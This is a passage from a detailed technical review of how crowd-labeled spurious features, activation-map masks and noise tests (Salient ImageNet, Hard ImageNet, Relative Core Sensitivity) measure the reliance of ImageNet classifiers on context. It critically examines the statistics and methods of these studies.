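It would help to know how many votes were this close, but neither Singla and Feizi nor Singla and colleagues publish any statistic on agreement between workers. The description of the study by Wang and colleagues doesn't include one either.

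A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that every worker gives the wrong answer with the same probability *e*, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} e^k (1-e)^{5-k}$$

Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$.

| Error rate of one worker | Majority is wrong | Two workers agree |
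|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 82% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 68% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 58% |

Even with an error rate of 5.8 percent, mistakes about core features can make up much of the spurious list, because most features are core. Workers labeled 12.6 percent of all pairs as spurious. Under this model, if individual workers are wrong 10 percent of the time, about 6 percent of those spurious labels are mistakes. If they are wrong 20 percent of the time, about 42 percent are. An individual error rate of 30 percent is impossible under this model, because workers would have labeled 16.3 percent of pairs as spurious even if every feature were core.

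Real errors are not independent, because an ambiguous heatmap can mislead several workers at once, while hardly anyone will get an obvious case wrong. The percentages are therefore only illustrations, but they show how much depends on a number that nobody has reported. Anyone could calculate the agreement rate from the votes on the website, but they would need to correct it for chance. Workers who ignored the images and voted for core 87 percent of the time would agree with each other 77 percent of the time.

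## How many features were labeled spurious

In the first audit, workers judged 1,160 class-feature pairs, five for each of 232 classes, and labeled 160 of the pairs (13.8 percent) spurious. Singla and Feizi report at least one spurious feature in 93 of the classes (40 percent). For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), workers labeled all five features spurious.

### The first 232 classes

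Singla and Feizi kept the first audit small to save money, and chose classes on which networks do especially well or badly. They measured performance by the share of a class's pictures that a network labels correctly and by the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. These can differ a lot. For example, a network that labels every small bird a junco will get all the juncos right, but most of its "junco" predictions will be wrong.

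They computed both numbers for a standard and a robust ResNet-50, which gave four rankings of the 1,000 classes. They took the top 50 and the bottom 50 classes from each ranking. Many classes appeared more than once among these 400 entries, leaving 232 different classes.

The sample leaves out most classes of middling accuracy, so it isn't random. It's hard to say which way that skews the results. A network may do badly on a class because it relies on the wrong cue or because the class looks like another one, and it may do well because the object is distinctive or the context is very reliable. Workers found spurious features at both extremes. They found at least one for admirals (a kind of butterfly), where a standard ResNet-50 correctly labels 99.8 percent of the training pictures, and at least one for projectiles, where it correctly labels only 53.5 percent. Singla and Feizi don't give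 separate rates of spurious features for the high-accuracy and low-accuracy classes.

### The other 768 classes

In the extension by Singla and colleagues, workers judged another 3,840 pairs and labeled 468 of them spurious, which lets readers check whether the first sample was unusual.

| | First audit | Extension | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 768 | 1,000 |
| Pairs | 1,160 | 3,840 | 5,000 |
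| Spurious pairs | 160 (13.8%) | 468 (12.2%) | 630 (12.6%) |
| Classes with at least one | 93 (40.1%) | 264 (34.4%) | 357 (35.7%) |
| Classes with all five | 3 (1.3%) | 12 (1.6%) | 15 (1.5%) |

Singla and colleagues give class counts only for all 1,000 classes together. The 264 and the 12 come from subtracting the first audit's numbers, which assumes that its labels stayed the same. A few may have changed, since 160 and 468 add up to 628, not 630. If 357 classes have a spurious feature and 15 of those have only spurious features, 342 should have both kinds, but Singla and colleagues count 324 in their error analysis, possibly because two digits were swapped. Both discrepancies are too small to affect the overall findings.

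The rates in the two batches are close. The biggest gap is in the share of classes with at least one spurious feature, which is 5.7 points lower in the extension. If the two groups of classes were alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Separately recruited workers labeled the second batch, so even a real gap could be due to the workers rather than the classes. Choosing the extremes may have raised the first audit's rates a little, but it can't have raised them much.

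### Fifteen classes with no core feature in the top five

Spurious features are bunched together in certain classes. If every pair had the same 12.6 percent chance of being spurious, whatever its class, the share of classes with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.126)^5 \approx 0.49$$

or about 490 classes, well above the actual 357. All five features would be spurious in about one class in 30,000. The real number is 15 in 1,000.

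*Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, lists these 15 classes: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. They paid workers to outline the object in each of 19,847 pictures, then compared the outlines with those for 20 classes more typical of ImageNet. The objects in the 15 classes take up much less of the picture and are more often off to one side.

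ImageNet test pictures are normally resized and cropped to a central square, which can remove part or all of an off-center object. The crop never removed more than a quarter of the object in the typical classes, but in the 15 classes it sometimes removed all of it, as in a picture labeled "hockey puck" that no longer shows a puck. A network can classify such a picture correctly only by using the context or guessing.

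Size and position don't explain every case. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that these subjects' surroundings are very easy to recognize, since the monkeys usually sit in dense foliage and the players stand on the green grass and brown dirt of a ball field.

### Backgrounds and other objects

Workers labeled backgrounds such as water around ducks and otters, cloudy skies and greenery as spurious. They also labeled separate objects as spurious, including food on a plate, vases, the fingers next to a band aid and the car body around a car wheel. Wang and colleagues write that such objects are among the most common spurious cues. Quite a few are people or parts of people, such as the hands holding a rhinoceros beetle or the legs below a miniskirt.

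The two kinds are not clearly separated. The form gives "flower in the background of bee" as an example of background, but Singla and colleagues list the flower unit for the class bee as a foreground feature. Unit 1556 is listed as a foreground feature for jacamar in the first paper and as a background feature for damselfly in the second. The form lists a tree branch as a separate object, although many people would call the branches behind a bird background. Neither paper reports how many of the 630 pairs belong to each kind, and some, like the Alpine ibex feature, don't clearly fit either.

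The front page of the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website gives a total of 5,000 features, but this counts class-feature pairs, and some units appear under several classes. The 630 spurious pairs therefore represent fewer than 630 different cues. Unit 925, the water unit, accounts for at least five of those pairs.

Some shared cues help explain why classifiers confuse classes that otherwise have little in common. Singla and Feizi attribute the confusion between titi (a monkey) and junco to tree branches, and the confusion between plate and ice cream to food. In other cases, the cue is the object itself in another class, such as the car's body for the various classes of car.

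### What the rates measure

Workers judged about one in eight of the top features in one robust network to be context. Each pair of a class and a feature counts equally in that figure, however much or little a classifier depends on it. For example, unit 925 counts as one spurious pair for hippopotamuses and one for mergansers. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions where the unit appears, a standard ResNet-50 lost 27.7 points of accuracy on hippopotamuses and 3.1 on mergansers.

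"One in three" is the share of classes with at least one spurious feature, rounded down from 35.7 percent. It depends heavily on how many features the workers see. Having them judge a sixth feature for every class could not have lowered this share, but it could have raised or lowered the share of spurious pairs. Wang and colleagues looked at 15 features per class in classifiers that predict gender or race from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. They found at least one spurious feature in every class, including a suit and tie for "male" and the color pink for "female". Their result can't be directly compared with the ImageNet figure to judge which dataset is more biased, because they examined three times as many features per class and the tasks are very different.

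Neither rate measures the share of *predictions* that depend on context. A classifier may use water as a cue for otters and still recognize most otters without it. It may also classify a picture correctly because of the background, even if all five top features for that class are core. Estimating the share of such predictions requires changing the pictures or comparing pictures that differ in context.

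Moayeri and colleagues removed the object from ImageNet's validation pictures of the 15 classes in three ways. They grayed out its pixels, grayed out the box around it, or covered that box with a neighboring piece of the picture. With each method, a standard vision transformer still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time. This was several times the rate for the 20 typical classes, so the figure can't be extended to the rest of ImageNet. The edited pictures are also unlike anything in the network's training data. Still, the figure is much closer than the pair count to what people usually mean when they ask how often a classifier relies on context.

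### Why the counts may be too low

The cutoff at five features, the cues that heatmaps miss, and the use of a single model all lower the counts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these gaps in general terms. They argue that the cues the method finds also matter to other models, but this doesn't account for cues that other models use and this one doesn't.

The best evidence that the Maryland audit missed spurious features comes from the Tübingen audit, which used combinations of units from a different robust network. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set around 100 classes, with one spurious feature for each, and write that the Maryland audit had reported none for 46 of them. The correct number is at most 44, because the 46 include bullet train and hamper, for which the Maryland papers show a spurious feature. Adding 44 classes to the crowd's 357 brings the total to about 400.

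The missed cues that Neuhaus and colleagues show are ordinary things: bird feeders for hummingbird, eucalyptus for koala, printed labels for hard disc and graffiti for freight car. Missing the graffiti is surprising, because the form given to the crowd workers used graffiti on a freight car as an example of a separate object. Singla and Feizi evidently knew about the cue, yet none of the class's five features was labeled spurious. Perhaps none of the five responded to graffiti separately from the side of the car.

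### Why they may be too high

Mistaken votes, by contrast, can raise the counts. They affect the class count more than the pair count, because a single wrong label is enough to put a class on the list. In the simple voting model described earlier, if each worker is wrong 10 percent of the time, about 4 percent of classes with five core features have at least one of them labeled spurious. If each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time, that rises to about 26 percent. Some of the 357 classes are therefore probably on the list by mistake.

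Heatmaps that cover both the object and its surroundings make such mistakes more likely. Singla and colleagues later had workers check whether each feature's heatmaps mark the same thing across many pictures, and spurious features failed this check more often than core ones. Counting only the pairs that passed lowers the spurious share from 12.6 to 11.5 percent. A failed check makes it less clear what the workers were judging, though it doesn't prove that the label was wrong.

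The form's examples may also have influenced a few labels. Workers read on the form that water is background for an albatross, that wires are not part of a cougar and that the baseball pitch is background for a player, so those who then judged these classes already had the answer. This affects perhaps ten classes, so it hardly changes the totals, but baseball player is one of the 15 classes with no core feature in the top five.

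Workers interpreting the question the same way could explain those 15 classes. Careless voting can't, since a majority would have had to be wrong five times for the same class. Dogs pull a dog sled by definition, and a patio without furniture may look like any other paved area. If workers had counted the dogs as part of the dog sled or the furniture as part of the patio, they could have labeled the same features core.

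## From feature labels to image masks

Crowd workers labeled each pair from five photographs. To test whether a classifier relies on a feature, researchers need many more photographs with the pattern's location marked. Marking it by hand would mean outlining the water in dozens of duck pictures and doing the same kind of work for the other 4,999 pairs. Singla and Feizi instead infer that if five pictures show what a unit responds to, its activation maps should mark the same thing in other pictures that activate it strongly, and the label should apply to those marks too.

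Singla and colleagues expect this because a network trained for accuracy will associate a pattern with a class only if enough of the class's training pictures contain it. A unit that contributes a lot to a class score should therefore have many pictures to mark. The argument doesn't establish how many, so both Maryland papers include a crowd study to test how widely the inference holds.

### From one label to 65 masks

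Unit 925, the water unit, is one of the top five features for the class drake (a male duck), and workers labeled it spurious. Singla and Feizi take the roughly 1,300 training pictures labeled "drake", sort them by the activation of unit 925 and keep the top 65, or 5 percent. They compute the unit's activation map for each of these pictures. Because workers labeled the unit spurious, each map becomes a *spurious mask*, and nobody has to look at the 65 pictures. If workers had labeled the unit core, the same maps would be *core masks*.

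The pictures come from a slightly different pool than before. Workers saw pictures that the robust model *predicted* to be drakes, while the masks are for pictures *labeled* as drakes in ImageNet. A goose on a pond that the model misclassified as a drake could be among the five, but not among the 65.

The other four features for drake go through the same steps. Workers labeled one of them spurious and three core, including at least one that responds to the bird's head. Five lists of 65 would give 325 pictures per class if they didn't overlap, but a drake with a clearly visible head on open water can be on several lists. The 232 classes in the first audit have 226 pictures each on average, so a typical picture has one or two masks.

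### Checking the first 65

Singla and Feizi then asked workers to compare two panels of pictures with heatmaps for each spurious feature. One panel showed the five pictures with the highest activations among the 65, and the other showed the five with the lowest. Workers said whether the heatmaps in both panels focused on the same thing or on different things, or whether one of the panels was unclear. Five workers judged each feature, and a majority answered "same" for 152 of the 160 features (95 percent).

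Comparing the two ends of the list is sensible because a unit that marks water in the 1st and 65th pictures probably also marks it in the 30th. But the study left out the 1,000 core features, which supply most of the masks.

It also tested consistency, not whether the label was right. If the red area covers part of the Alpine ibex and part of the mountain in every picture, workers should answer "same", and the feature passes and keeps its doubtful label.

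### Checking the top 260

Singla and colleagues extended the check to all 5,000 pairs and to the 260 pictures with the highest activations for each, about 20 percent of a class. For each pair, they chose the five pictures with the lowest activations among the 260 and ten more at random. They arranged these 15 by activation in three panels of five. Workers first marked any heatmap that looked different from at least three others in its panel, then judged whether the three panels focused on the same thing.

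| Label | Pairs | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4,370 | 4,216 | 96.48% |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 | 86.83% |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 | 95.26% |

A spurious feature was almost four times as likely to fail as a core one. This is probably because nearly every picture of a class contains the object, but not all contain a particular piece of context. If only 150 drake pictures showed much water, the water unit would have to respond to something else in the remaining 110. Spurious features also did worse here than in the first study, where 95 percent passed. The larger set, the third panel, the new classes or a stricter rule for passing may explain this.

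The 2022 paper gives two rules for accepting a pair, and it isn't certain which one produced these numbers. The main text requires a majority of the pair's five workers to answer "same". The appendix requires at least four workers to answer "same", and at least four to mark none of the 15 heatmaps as different. Wang and colleagues repeat the four-worker rule and report the same total of 4,763. The two rules are unlikely to have given the same total, so one description is probably wrong.

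The difference affects how much agreement the 95 percent represents. If every worker independently answers "same" with the same probability, a pass rate of 95.26 percent under the majority rule requires that probability to be only about 81 or 82 percent. Requiring four "same" answers raises the necessary probability to about 93 percent, even before applying the condition on single heatmaps.

Another problem is that ten of the 15 pictures were drawn at random, so most panels would not have included the five pictures behind the original label. The study therefore shows that a unit marks the same thing across the 260 pictures, but it doesn't directly show that the first group of workers saw that thing. The first study is better on this point because its upper panel came from the very top of the list. Neither paper mentions control tasks, such as panels from two different units, that would show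 how often workers answer "same" when they shouldn't.

### How many masks, and how many of them workers checked

The first dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 pictures. Its successor, Salient ImageNet-1M, covers all 1,000 classes and splits the entire ImageNet training set into two parts. The test set has 226,946 pictures, each among the top 65 for at least one of its class's five features. The new training set has the other 1,054,221. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has already been trained on the test pictures and their correct labels, so they are new only to a network trained solely on the new training set.

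The number of masks depends on how far down each list one goes.

| Set | Pictures | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 65 for 1,160 pairs (first dataset) | 52,521 | 75,400 |
| Top 65 for 5,000 pairs (test set) | 226,946 | 325,000 |
| Top 260 for the 4,216 core pairs that passed | 565,950 | 1,096,160 |
| All pictures, five features each (website) | 1,281,167 | 6,405,835 |

Singla and colleagues put "1M" in the dataset's name for the number of validated masks, shown in the third row. The 547 spurious pairs that passed add another 142,220. Together, these are about 19 percent of the 6,405,835 masks that the University of Maryland advertises on the dataset's website. "Validated" overstates the checking, because workers looked at only 15 of the 260 masks for each pair, and the rest were accepted on that basis. In all, workers saw at most 75,000 masks in this study, or just over 1 percent of the website's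 total.

Singla and colleagues warn that masks beyond the top 260 may be lower in quality, and suggest that users set their own cutoff. A cutoff is useful because the method scales each activation map separately, so a picture can get a mask for a feature it doesn't contain. For example, a picture of a drake on a lawn ranks last in its class for water but still gets a "water" mask, which marks whatever activates the unit slightly more than the rest of the picture. The website's total includes five masks for every picture, whether or not the features are present.

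Researchers still use the dataset. In *Seeing Through Distractions* (October 2026), Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera used it to test methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of an image. They found that when a region lowers the score of the class in question, several common methods often give it more credit than an alternative from game theory does.

### Merging the masks

Some pictures have several masks of the same kind. To get a single mask, Singla and Feizi take the highest value at each pixel:

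$$c_{p,q} = \max_{j} \; m^{(j)}_{p,q}$$

Here $m^{(j)}_{p,q}$ is the value of feature *j*'s mask at row *p* and column *q*. The maximum runs over the class's core features for which the image is among the top 65. If the mask for a drake's head has the value 0.3 at some pixel and the mask for its wing has 0.8, the merged core mask has 0.8 there. Spurious masks are merged in the same way. Taking the maximum preserves a strong mark from a single feature, which an average would dilute with weak marks from the others.

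Wang and colleagues do average the core maps, but they do so to crop a picture to its object. They keep only pixels above 0.9, draw a box around them and enlarge it by 20 percent in each dimension. Cropping needs only the object's rough location, so it doesn't matter much if the mask misses parts of the object.

### Why the core masks needed enlarging

A merged mask still covers only what its features respond to. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a mask may not cover its pattern completely, and a pattern may be only one part of the object. If the head is the only core feature for which a drake image is listed, the rest of the bird is unmarked. Each map comes from a coarse grid, which also blurs the edges.

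Spurious masks have the opposite problem and cover too much. Singla and colleagues show one that is centered on the background but also covers much of the object. For drake, the two spurious features have larger masks on average than the three core ones, judging by how much noise they let through in later tests. Singla and Feizi consider imprecise masks acceptable because the noise added to the marked regions is mild enough to leave the content recognizable. The picture as a whole does stay recognizable, but when a mask covers both the water and the duck, we can't tell whether noise on one or the other caused a drop in accuracy.

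In the second paper, Singla and colleagues therefore treated everything outside the core mask as context, instead of using separate spurious masks to measure reliance on context. The two regions now barely overlap, and the analysis can include all 985 classes with at least one core feature, instead of only the 357 with a spurious one. But gaps in the core mask become more serious, because any part of the object that the mask misses now counts as context.

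To fill those gaps, they enlarge the core mask by *dilation*. Each pixel takes the highest value in the 5-by-5 window around it:

$$[\mathrm{dil}(c)]_{p,q} = \max_{u,v \in \{-2,\dots,2\}} c_{p+u,\,q+v}$$

One round extends a bright area by two pixels in every direction. They run 15 rounds, which extends it by 30 pixels, roughly the width of one block in the original grid. This has the same effect as a single round with a 61-by-61 window, so even one bright pixel grows into a square that covers about 7 percent of a standard 224-by-224 picture.

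Dilation doesn't distinguish between the rest of the object and whatever is next to it. The fingers holding a band aid or the wires in front of a cougar can easily be within 30 pixels of the core mask, and they then count as core even though workers labeled them spurious. Singla and colleagues note a similar bias in training with these masks, where dilation favors spurious features close to the object. They leave the masks undilated in their own training runs.

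The revised test also no longer uses the spurious labels directly. It treats any region not marked as a core feature as context, whether or not workers identified it as something like water or fingers. The test can therefore pick up cues that the audit missed, but it can't show which cue caused a drop in accuracy.

The masks match images that have been resized and center-cropped in the standard way for ImageNet. Training on random crops, a common technique, therefore requires either computing new activation maps during training or first making masks for the uncropped images.

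### Hard ImageNet: outlines drawn by hand

The 15 classes with no core feature in the top five have no core masks. Moayeri and colleagues collected object outlines for these classes in Hard ImageNet. There are only 19,097 outlines for training pictures and 750 for validation pictures, compared with millions of automatic masks, but the outlines follow the actual object.

Moayeri and colleagues controlled quality much more strictly than the labeling studies did. Workers first took an entrance exam in which they outlined one object from each class. Outlines were scored by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the worker's outline and the correct one divided by the total area the two cover. Workers needed at least 0.65 to pass. During the main task, 5 to 10 percent of the pictures were hidden checks with known outlines, on which workers averaged 0.76. Five workers outlined the object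 in each validation picture, and the final outline contains the pixels that most of them included.

Moayeri and colleagues removed the objects and tested networks that choose among all 1,000 classes. They also refitted the last layer of two networks to choose only among the 15 classes, where guessing would be right 7 percent of the time.

| Picture | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
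| Unchanged | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object grayed out | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Box around the object grayed out | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box covered with a neighboring piece | 81.2% | 67.4% |

These percentages are striking, but the task makes them likely because the network has to pick a class even when the object is covered. A gymnast in midair above a gray rectangle is a better match for "balance beam" than for "hockey puck" or "snorkel". The results show that context is usually enough to choose among these 15 classes, but not that a network ignores the object when it is visible.

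Two other tests address that more directly. When Moayeri and colleagues added equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background, the background noise often did more damage. They also compared the outlines with the regions highlighted by GradCAM, a method that shows which parts of an image were most important to a prediction. The overlap was lower than for typical classes with every network they tried. In some of the worst cases, GradCAM highlighted the gymnast instead of the beam, the dogs instead of the sled, or the letter keys instead of the space bar. This comparison is biased against small objects, because a coarse highlight can't match a thin outline well even if it is in the right place.

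Moayeri and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the network's reliance on context. One adds noise outside the object during training and penalizes the network for sensitivity to that region. The other refits the last layer on 200 pictures per class, half with the strongest context and half with the weakest. Neither had much effect. With both together, the ResNet-50's accuracy with the box grayed out fell from 69.4 to 63.6 percent, but its accuracy on unchanged pictures also fell, from 94.3 to 91.3 percent. They retrained only the last layer, so the units below it still responded to the same patterns.

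### Does object size explain the reliance on context?

Moayeri and colleagues attribute much of the problem to objects that are small and off-center. Fifteen classes chosen for their spurious features are too few to establish this. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They erased the object from the validation images, filled the hole with plausible background and recorded how often a modern network still predicted the right class. The network did so more often in classes with small, off-center objects, but the correlation was weak. The 15 classes include the one with the least centered objects in ImageNet, volleyball, and the one with the smallest, balance beam.

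Fatima and colleagues also varied size and position directly. They cut out the box around each object, resized it and pasted it onto either its own background or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with the object in the center.

| Width of the pasted box | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |
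| 84 pixels | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 points |
| 56 pixels | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |

The background matters more as the object shrinks, which supports Moayeri and colleagues' finding about size. Position matters much less. Moving the smallest box to a corner lowered accuracy by another 6 points on its own background and by less than 2 on a random one. The pasted boxes look artificial and include a little of the original surroundings, so the exact numbers aren't reliable estimates for ordinary photographs.

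The same work suggests that Hard ImageNet leaves out some of the classes that depend most on context. Fatima and colleagues name eleven classes that their network often recognized with the object erased. Only snorkel and volleyball are among Hard ImageNet's 15, while the others include potter's wheel, gondola and geyser. Workers had labeled at least one feature of each of these three classes as spurious, but a class qualifies for Hard ImageNet only if all five of its features are.

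## Measuring reliance by adding noise to marked regions

A mask shows only where a cue appears in a picture. To find out whether a classifier uses the cue, Singla and Feizi add noise to the marked region and count how often the classifier still gives the right answer. They can test any ImageNet classifier this way, because they use the robust model only to produce the masks.

### Noise instead of a black patch

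They disturb a region by adding random noise. For an image *x* and a mask *m*, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where *z* contains an independent random number for every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the overall strength. Singla and Feizi mostly use $\sigma = 0.25$. Where the mask is 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.25, and where the mask is 0.2, only 0.05. The picture becomes grainy but stays recognizable.

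Singla and Feizi decided against filling the region with black, which would remove the cue entirely, because ImageNet classifiers were not trained on pictures with black regions. The black patch itself, rather than the missing cue, might cause a wrong answer. It would also delete any part of the object that an imprecise mask covers.

Noise doesn't remove every cue from a region. It differs from pixel to pixel, so it mostly cancels out over a large area, and a pond keeps its average color even when its ripples disappear. A classifier that relies on the color may lose little accuracy, so a small drop doesn't show that a classifier ignores the region.

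### The drake and other results from 2021

In their first audit, from October 2021, Singla and Feizi added noise to one feature at a time. In their clearest example, the drake, a standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4 percent of the pictures correctly without noise. Accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when they added noise to either of the two spurious features, one of which is water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added it to any of the three core features, such as the bird's head.

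Each drop comes from 65 pictures, so 41.5 points is 27 pictures and 4.6 points is three. That difference is far too large to be chance. But the 65 pictures for the water feature are those that activate it most, so they show how the network treats drakes surrounded by a lot of water, not drakes in general. The network had also trained on all of these pictures and may have memorized some of them, and nobody knows how that affects its response to noise.

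Because larger masks let in more noise, Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with similar average amounts of noise, and found similar trends.

In 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Three of the 93 classes have no core feature to compare, so the share is 34 out of 90. The criterion is lenient because it compares the spurious feature where noise does the most damage with the core feature where it does the least. A class that meets it could also meet the opposite criterion if it has a sensitive core feature and an insensitive spurious one.

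Singla and Feizi then combined the features into two overall scores, each named for the regions left free of noise. *Core accuracy* is the accuracy when noise covers the spurious regions, and *spurious accuracy* is the accuracy when noise covers the core regions. In their view, a good classifier has high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. They acknowledge that core accuracy is incomplete, since any spurious feature that the audit missed stays free of noise.

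They computed both scores for four standard networks: a ResNet-50, a wider version of it and two sizes of EfficientNet. At every noise level, each network lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They concluded that trained models do not distinguish between the two.

The averages hide large differences between classes. Without noise, one network classified every triumphal arch and every ostrich correctly. At $\sigma = 2$, which is eight times the usual strength, its core accuracy was still about 40 percent for arches but almost zero for ostriches.

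### Repairing the test

In March 2022, Singla and colleagues criticized this version of the test. It depended on the spurious masks, which are less reliable and can overlap with the core masks. It also computed core accuracy only on pictures with a spurious mask and spurious accuracy only on pictures with a core mask. The two accuracies were therefore measured on different pictures and even different classes.

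The following table compares it with their revised test.

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise for core accuracy | Spurious masks | Everything outside the enlarged core mask |
| Noise for spurious accuracy | Core masks | Enlarged core mask |
| Pictures for core accuracy | Those with a spurious mask | Those with a core mask |
| Pictures for spurious accuracy | Those with a core mask | The same pictures |
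| Networks tested | 4 | 42 |

Singla and colleagues measure core accuracy on the altered images $x + \sigma\,(z \odot (1-\tilde c))$ and spurious accuracy on $x + \sigma\,(z \odot \tilde c)$, where $\tilde c$ is the enlarged core mask and $\sigma = 0.25$. They calculate accuracy within each class and then average over the 985 classes with a core feature, so classes with more images don't count for more.

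The finding that networks lose equal accuracy from both kinds of noise did not hold after this revision. A standard ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points of accuracy when the noise fell outside the core mask and 34.6 points when it fell inside. All 42 networks lost more from noise inside the mask. Four of them, including a wide ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B4, became slightly more accurate with noise outside it.

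The revision may have overcorrected. Enlarging the core mask counts some nearby context as core. It also increases the amount of noise inside the mask and reduces the amount outside, which the test doesn't adjust for. The true balance between core and spurious reliance in these networks may lie somewhere between the results of the two versions. Neither version undermines the drake result, which came from examining one feature at a time.

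### Relative Core Sensitivity

Networks also differ in how well they tolerate noise, which complicates comparisons between them. A network that noise barely affects will have nearly equal core and spurious accuracies, however much it relies on context. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for a network with the same average.

Let *C* be the core accuracy, *S* the spurious accuracy and $\bar a = (C+S)/2$ their mean, which serves as a rough measure of noise tolerance. To find the largest possible gap for a given mean, raise *C* and lower *S* by equal amounts until one of them reaches its limit:

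- If the mean is at least one half, *C* reaches 1 first. Then $S = 2\bar a - 1$, and the gap is $2(1-\bar a)$.
- If the mean is at most one half, *S* reaches 0 first. Then $C = 2\bar a$, and the gap is $2\bar a$.

The smaller of these two values is always the right one, which gives *Relative Core Sensitivity*, or RCS:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

A value of 1 means the gap is as large as it can be, and 0 means noise reduces accuracy equally inside and outside the core mask. For example, a ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained had a core accuracy of 52.02 percent and a spurious accuracy of 12.12 percent. The gap is 39.90 points and the mean is 32.07 percent, so the largest possible gap is 64.14 points, and the value is 39.90 / 64.14 = 0.62.

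When the mean accuracy is below one half, RCS is the difference between the two accuracies divided by their sum. When it is above one half, RCS is the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum. A difference of a few points can therefore give an accurate network a low score.

The measure comes from *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), where it is called relative foreground sensitivity. That study used RIVAL10, a smaller dataset that groups pictures from 20 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones and includes an outline of the whole object in each picture.

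### Forty-two networks

Singla and colleagues used this measure to compare 22 convolutional networks with 20 vision transformers. Convolutional networks such as ResNets first process small neighborhoods of pixels, then combine the results. Transformers divide the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the start. The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so they concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features. They suspect that transformers lack a helpful built-in assumption about images.

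The lowest scores, 0.14 and 0.12, belong to two CLIP transformers. CLIP learns from images paired with text. It can classify a picture "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing the picture with short descriptions of each class. Singla and colleagues suggest that the text may introduce additional spurious cues. A later test on natural images by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite.

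The following table shows some of the results.

| Network | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 |
| Robust ResNet-50, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
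| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |

Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. All of that decline comes from the networks trained with the larger limit, $\varepsilon = 3$. Those trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ scored slightly higher than ordinary ResNets of the same size. The masks came from a ResNet-50 trained with $\varepsilon = 3$, so the audits use a model that appears to depend on context more than usual. That may help them find spurious features, but it also makes the count of spurious features a poor guide to other networks.

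Accuracy without noise doesn't predict these scores well. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, an older convolutional network, are within 0.4 points of each other without noise, but their core accuracies are 91.2 and 81.9 percent.

### Do transformers rely more on context?

The scores alone don't establish the claim. DeiT-B/16 has one of the low RCS values that support it, but also the highest core accuracy of all 42 networks. It lost only 1.1 points when noise covered everything outside the core mask. Its RCS is low because noise on the object also had little effect on its accuracy.

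Nearly all of the difference between the two groups as a whole also comes from noise on the object. In Singla and colleagues' full results, the median loss from noise outside the core mask is 2.3 points for the 14 transformers trained on labels in the usual way and 2.7 points for the 13 comparable convolutional networks. The median loss from noise inside the mask is 8.1 points for the transformers and 34.0 points for the convolutional networks.

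This result could mean that the transformers fall back on context when the object is noisy, or that they are better at recognizing noisy objects, which would be a strength. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a person can still recognize the object, so a classifier that recognized noisy objects as well as a person would have high spurious accuracy, and its RCS would be a poor measure of its reliance on context. Dividing by the largest possible gap doesn't help, because it rescales the gap regardless of what caused it.

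Results for single spurious features also go against the claim. The table shows how many points of accuracy four networks lost when noise covered a background feature of each class.

| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 (transformer) | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 53.8 |
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 67.7 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 75.4 |
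| Bee | 40.0 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 36.9 |

The ordinary transformer lost less than the ResNet-50 in every row. CLIP lost a lot, and its accuracy on sloths fell to zero. These are examples the researchers chose, with 65 pictures each, so they can't replace an average over all classes. They suggest that the result for CLIP is better supported than the one for transformers in general. But the comparison isn't quite fair to CLIP, because the other networks had trained on these pictures and their labels.

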